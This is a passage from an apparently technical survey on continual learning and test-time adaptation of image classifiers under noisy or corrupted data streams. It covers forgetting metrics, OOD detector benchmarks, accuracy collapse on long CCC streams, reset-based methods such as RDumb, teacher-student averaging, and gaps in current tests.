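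Averages can also hide which conditions are dangerous, and for a car the worst condition probably matters more than the average one. With random pixels, TENT still beat the source model on five of the 15 corruptions. It led by 28 points on images with Gaussian noise and trailed by 38 on images with elastic distortion. SoTTA fell below the source model only on images with changed brightness, and by less than half a point.

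### Why noise can reduce forgetting

For learners with labelled tasks, the usual measures are average accuracy and average forgetting. Noise can lower accuracy while making the forgetting score look better, because a model that learns a task poorly from wrong labels has less accuracy to lose later.

Suppose a model trained on clean labels reaches 80% accuracy on a task and ends at 60%, so it has forgotten 20 points. A second model, trained with many wrong labels, reaches only 50% and ends at 45%, so it has forgotten 5 points. The second model's forgetting score is a quarter of the first's, which makes it look better even though its final accuracy is lower.

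The results of Shanbhag and colleagues on Tiny ImageNet follow this pattern. With a randomly selected memory, wrong labels lowered final accuracy from 42.1% to 37.1%, but forgetting also fell, from 12.9 points to 9.9. Adding accuracy and forgetting gives roughly the average of the model's best accuracy on each task, which fell from about 55% to 47%. The sum is approximate because the last task counts towards accuracy but not forgetting. The noise mainly reduced how well the model learned each task in the first place, and this improved the forgetting score.

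The same problem affects comparisons between methods. With wrong labels, CARES forgot more than BCSR (7.8 points against 5.5), but its final accuracy was 8.7 points higher. Shanbhag and colleagues argue that final accuracy matters more here, which seems right. Also reporting the best accuracy on each task would show whether a method failed to learn a task or learned it and then forgot it.

Forgetting and final accuracy can rank methods differently even on clean data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 continual learners on clean CIFAR-100 data. GDumb forgot less than plain replay (an average of 17.3 points versus 36.7) but had lower final accuracy (18.9% versus 34.6%).

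The ranking of methods can also depend on when accuracy is measured. At the end of training, iCaRL was well ahead of DER, another replay method, with 44.3% accuracy against 36.5%. Averaged over every stage of training, DER was slightly ahead, with 57.2% against 56.8%. An engineer who uses the model throughout training might prefer the average.

### A benchmark for detectors in continual learners

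Gupta and colleagues built their benchmark mainly to find out which OOD detectors work in a model that keeps learning. They split CIFAR-100 into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. After each task, they counted the classes learned so far as known and those in all later tasks as unknown. They scored detection by AUROC and by the error rate at a 95% true positive rate, averaged the scores over the tasks, and repeated everything with three class orders.

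Pairing the 15 learners with 14 detectors gave 210 combinations. Adding each of three training methods meant to improve detection to six of the learners gave another 252. One of these methods, outlier exposure, used 300,000 unrelated images and works much like the confidence loss that Lee and colleagues used with web images.

These are the results with ten tasks. Accuracy is the average over all stages, and the detector simply uses the probability of the likeliest class:

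| Learner | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Accuracy with outlier exposure (%) | AUROC with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data so far | 76.3 | 0.74 | 72.6 | 0.77 |
| BiC | 62.0 | 0.65 | 55.9 | 0.72 |
| DynamicER | 59.6 | 0.58 | 66.5 | 0.61 |
| iCaRL | 57.7 | 0.63 | 24.9 | 0.55 |
| ER-ACE | 57.2 | 0.66 | 50.7 | 0.66 |
| Plain replay | 54.4 | 0.65 | 54.1 | 0.72 |
| LwF | 45.6 | 0.61 | 26.3 | 0.59 |

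Gupta and colleagues conclude that a strong continual learner is necessary but not sufficient for good detection. "Necessary" seems too strong, because LwF detected unknown classes better than DynamicER despite being 14 points less accurate. LwF uses distillation without a memory, while DynamicER adds new parts to the network for new tasks.

Simple detectors based on the model's outputs were the most reliable across learners. Distance-based detectors, such as the Mahalanobis distance, usually did much worse, probably because their stored class averages become outdated as the features change. The Mahalanobis distance worked best with iCaRL, which also classifies images by their distance from class averages.

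Outlier exposure helped DynamicER on both measures but more than halved iCaRL's accuracy. The small gain that Lee and colleagues got from the confidence loss may therefore not hold for other learners.

The benchmark also gives better evidence than He and Zhu's on whether sequential training harms a detector. When the model trained on all the data so far, AUROC was 0.74 with 5, 10 and 20 tasks, so splitting the classes more finely didn't by itself make detection harder. But AUROC fell as the number of tasks rose for all six continual learners in the table. iCaRL's fell from 0.68 with 5 tasks to 0.56 with 20.

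Gupta and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark as unrealistic because it uses equal amounts of known and unknown data, but their own design also averages 50% unknown classes. With ten tasks, the unknown share falls from 90% after the first task to 10% after the ninth. AUROC doesn't depend on these proportions, so they don't bias it, but it also doesn't measure how many false alarms a detector would produce when unknowns are rare.

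### What detection scores leave out

The detectors in this benchmark do not affect what the models train on, so a missed unknown counts as the same error whether it would have been harmless or would have entered the replay memory with a wrong label.

False rejections have the same problem. Suppose two detectors each wrongly reject 50 of 1,000 truck images, a false rejection rate of 5%. One rejects 50 at random, which hardly affects the model's accuracy. The other rejects all 50 trucks photographed at night, so the model never learns what a truck looks like in the dark.

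Detection mistakes can have a large effect on learning even when the detection scores look acceptable. The effect can also be small when the scores look poor, as with PLDA, because a person corrected its mistakes.

A more informative test would train the same learner three times, once with no filter, once with the real filter and once with a perfect filter that uses the true labels. Cao and colleagues did this for CLIP. The gap in later accuracy between the real and perfect filters shows how much accuracy is lost to detection errors, which AUROC can't measure.

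### Collapse without any foreign data

A model that fails on a noisy stream might have failed even if every image were relevant. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested this with streams of only relevant images, called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each stream had 7.5 million corrupted ImageNet images, with each corruption fading out as the next came in. They adjusted the severities to keep the source model's accuracy steady, so that a fall in the adapted model's accuracy would reflect the adaptation and not harder images. They define collapse as accuracy below that of the source model.

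The first column below is an older test with a tenth as many images, in which 15 corruptions follow one another abruptly. The others are CCC at three levels of difficulty:

| Method | Shorter test (%) | CCC easy (%) | CCC medium (%) | CCC hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| TENT | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
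| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA is EATA without the penalty on changing the weights. In the shorter test it looked better than EATA, but on the medium CCC streams its accuracy was about 1%.

RDumb is ETA, except that it resets to the source model every 1,000 updates. With 64 images per update, it resets about 117 times per stream. This works because ETA reaches its best accuracy after about 200 updates and then declines more slowly, so each reset loses little accuracy. The exact interval isn't critical, since accuracy in a separate tuning test stayed between 46.0% and 46.7% for intervals from 500 to 2,000 updates.

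Resetting doesn't always help. With one of the nine networks Press and colleagues tried, RDumb scored 8.0% on the hard streams, while the source model scored 9.3%.

These results show that any claim about noise needs a long clean run as a control. A CCC stream is 375 times as long as each of Gong and colleagues' half-noise CIFAR10-C streams, which had 20,000 images. In Li and Shelhamer's continuous ImageNet-C test, TENT did worse than the source model, and about two thirds of that gap remained without the photographs of other objects.

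The two kinds of failure also have different causes. On CCC, recalculating the batch statistics without any training performed well above the source model at every difficulty, so the training step causes the collapse. Random pixels, in contrast, harmed performance mostly through the batch statistics.

### Are resets still competitive in 2026?

RDumb is still a common baseline, but newer methods have beaten it. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, a 2023 study of streams in which the same conditions keep returning, reports lower error than RDumb at every reset frequency tested. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when its predictions start to drift instead of on a fixed schedule, and gains 2 to 3 points on the medium CCC streams.

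Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) argue in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* that fixed resets come too early or too late and erase useful knowledge. Their method resets when predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, starting with the layers nearest the output. They report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on the hard CCC streams. This is presumably a relative gain, since accuracies on those streams are so low.

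A burst of static could set off that trigger and cause a needless reset, because models tend to put random pixels in one class, which could make the predictions look concentrated. CCC can't be used to test this because it contains no static.

Another approach changes the teacher. Many adaptation methods train the model, called the student, to agree with a teacher that is a running average of the student's past weights. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, compared this with a teacher whose weights never change, using the training losses of two existing methods:

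| Training loss | Teacher | ImageNet-C once (%) | ImageNet-C 20 times (%) | CCC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | None | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Consistency | Running average | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency | Fixed | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive | Running average | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive | Fixed | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

The two teachers look about equal after a single pass. Averaging only delays the collapse, because the source model's influence fades. The teacher keeps a share $\beta$ of its old weights at each update, so the source model's share is $\beta^n$ after $n$ updates. With the usual $\beta=0.999$, this is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their mistakes.

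A slower average doesn't solve the problem. With CoTTA on ImageNet-C, $\beta=0.9999$ beat the fixed teacher over 20 repetitions but was clearly worse by 100. Sójka and colleagues therefore suggest that the best setting can depend on the length of the test, which makes it hard to choose one for a model that has to run indefinitely.

### Reporting what a test measures

Because tests can be set up in so many ways, a single accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the paper also describes the test. *CLEVA-Compass* (Mundt, Lang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard chart for this. The inner part, a star diagram, shows a method's assumptions, such as whether unknown classes can appear, whether the learner can ask for labels and whether it keeps old examples. The outer part marks which of 15 measures a paper reports, including forgetting, stored data, computing time and the order of the tasks.

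One of the 15 is openness, the proportion of the data that comes from the distribution of interest compared with data that may be unknown or corrupted. It is the closest of them to a noise rate, and reporting it would help. Shanbhag and colleagues, for example, refer readers to an earlier paper for their label-noise procedure instead of stating the share of wrong labels. But openness alone doesn't show whether 5% of the data is static or deer, or whether static appears in every batch or fills a single hour. A chart for contaminated streams would also need the columns of the table at the start of this section.

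The chart is meant to show when two results shouldn't be compared. Mundt and colleagues warn that filling in more of it doesn't make a method better.

In *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025) make the more basic argument that splitting a dataset into tasks with separate classes encourages methods that work only in that set-up. Their example is a robot that pushes boxes whose contents are distributed differently. The right push depends on the centre of mass, which can vary continuously, so there are no separate tasks to identify and no sudden shift for an OOD detector to find. Dust on a camera lens also builds up gradually, so no particular frame is the first bad one.

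They also argue that some forgetting is desirable. If the model learned an old solution from a few examples and fitted them imperfectly, it may have to change its behaviour in those cases to improve overall. A measure that treats every drop in performance on old data as a failure would penalise that change.

Mitchell and colleagues also make a point that applies directly to novelty scores: whether data counts as new can depend on the direction of the comparison. If the memory contains trucks and cyclists and the stream contains only trucks, nothing in the stream is new, but if the two are swapped, the cyclists are new. A distance that is the same in both directions cannot capture this difference. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, one broad and one narrow. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard directional measure, is 2.8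 bits in one direction and 20.5 in the other.

### Three missing tests

The most obvious gap is in testing realistic amounts of noise. The lowest nonzero share of random pixels in Gong and colleagues' experiment was 33%. Smaller shares are harder to study because their effects are easily lost in sampling error. With 10,000 relevant images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, so a single run can't reliably detect a loss of half a point. Longer streams would solve this. If 0.1% of the images in a CCC stream consisted of static, there would be 7,500 of them, and small errors would have enough time to build up.

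These tests also rarely include noise that comes and goes. A loose cable that fails in bursts may fill one batch in 100 entirely with static, whereas shuffling the same 1% of static frames into the data puts fewer than one in a batch of 64 on average. Li and Shelhamer sent foreign images in separate batches, but these images made up half or more of the data. The tests built around recurring conditions usually repeat a corruption of relevant images, such as fog. A test with a recurring fault could check whether the cable's second failure does more or less damage than the first, and how long the model takes to recover from each.

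The third gap concerns unknowns that later become relevant. In Gupta and colleagues' benchmark, every unknown class later becomes a known one, but the learner then receives labelled images of it, so what it did with the earlier images makes no difference. A better test would show the learner unlabelled deer during the first task and provide a few deer labels in the fourth. It would compare a learner that discarded the early deer images with one that set them aside, giving both the same number of labels. The difference in their final accuracy on deer would show how much accuracy was lost through the false rejections.
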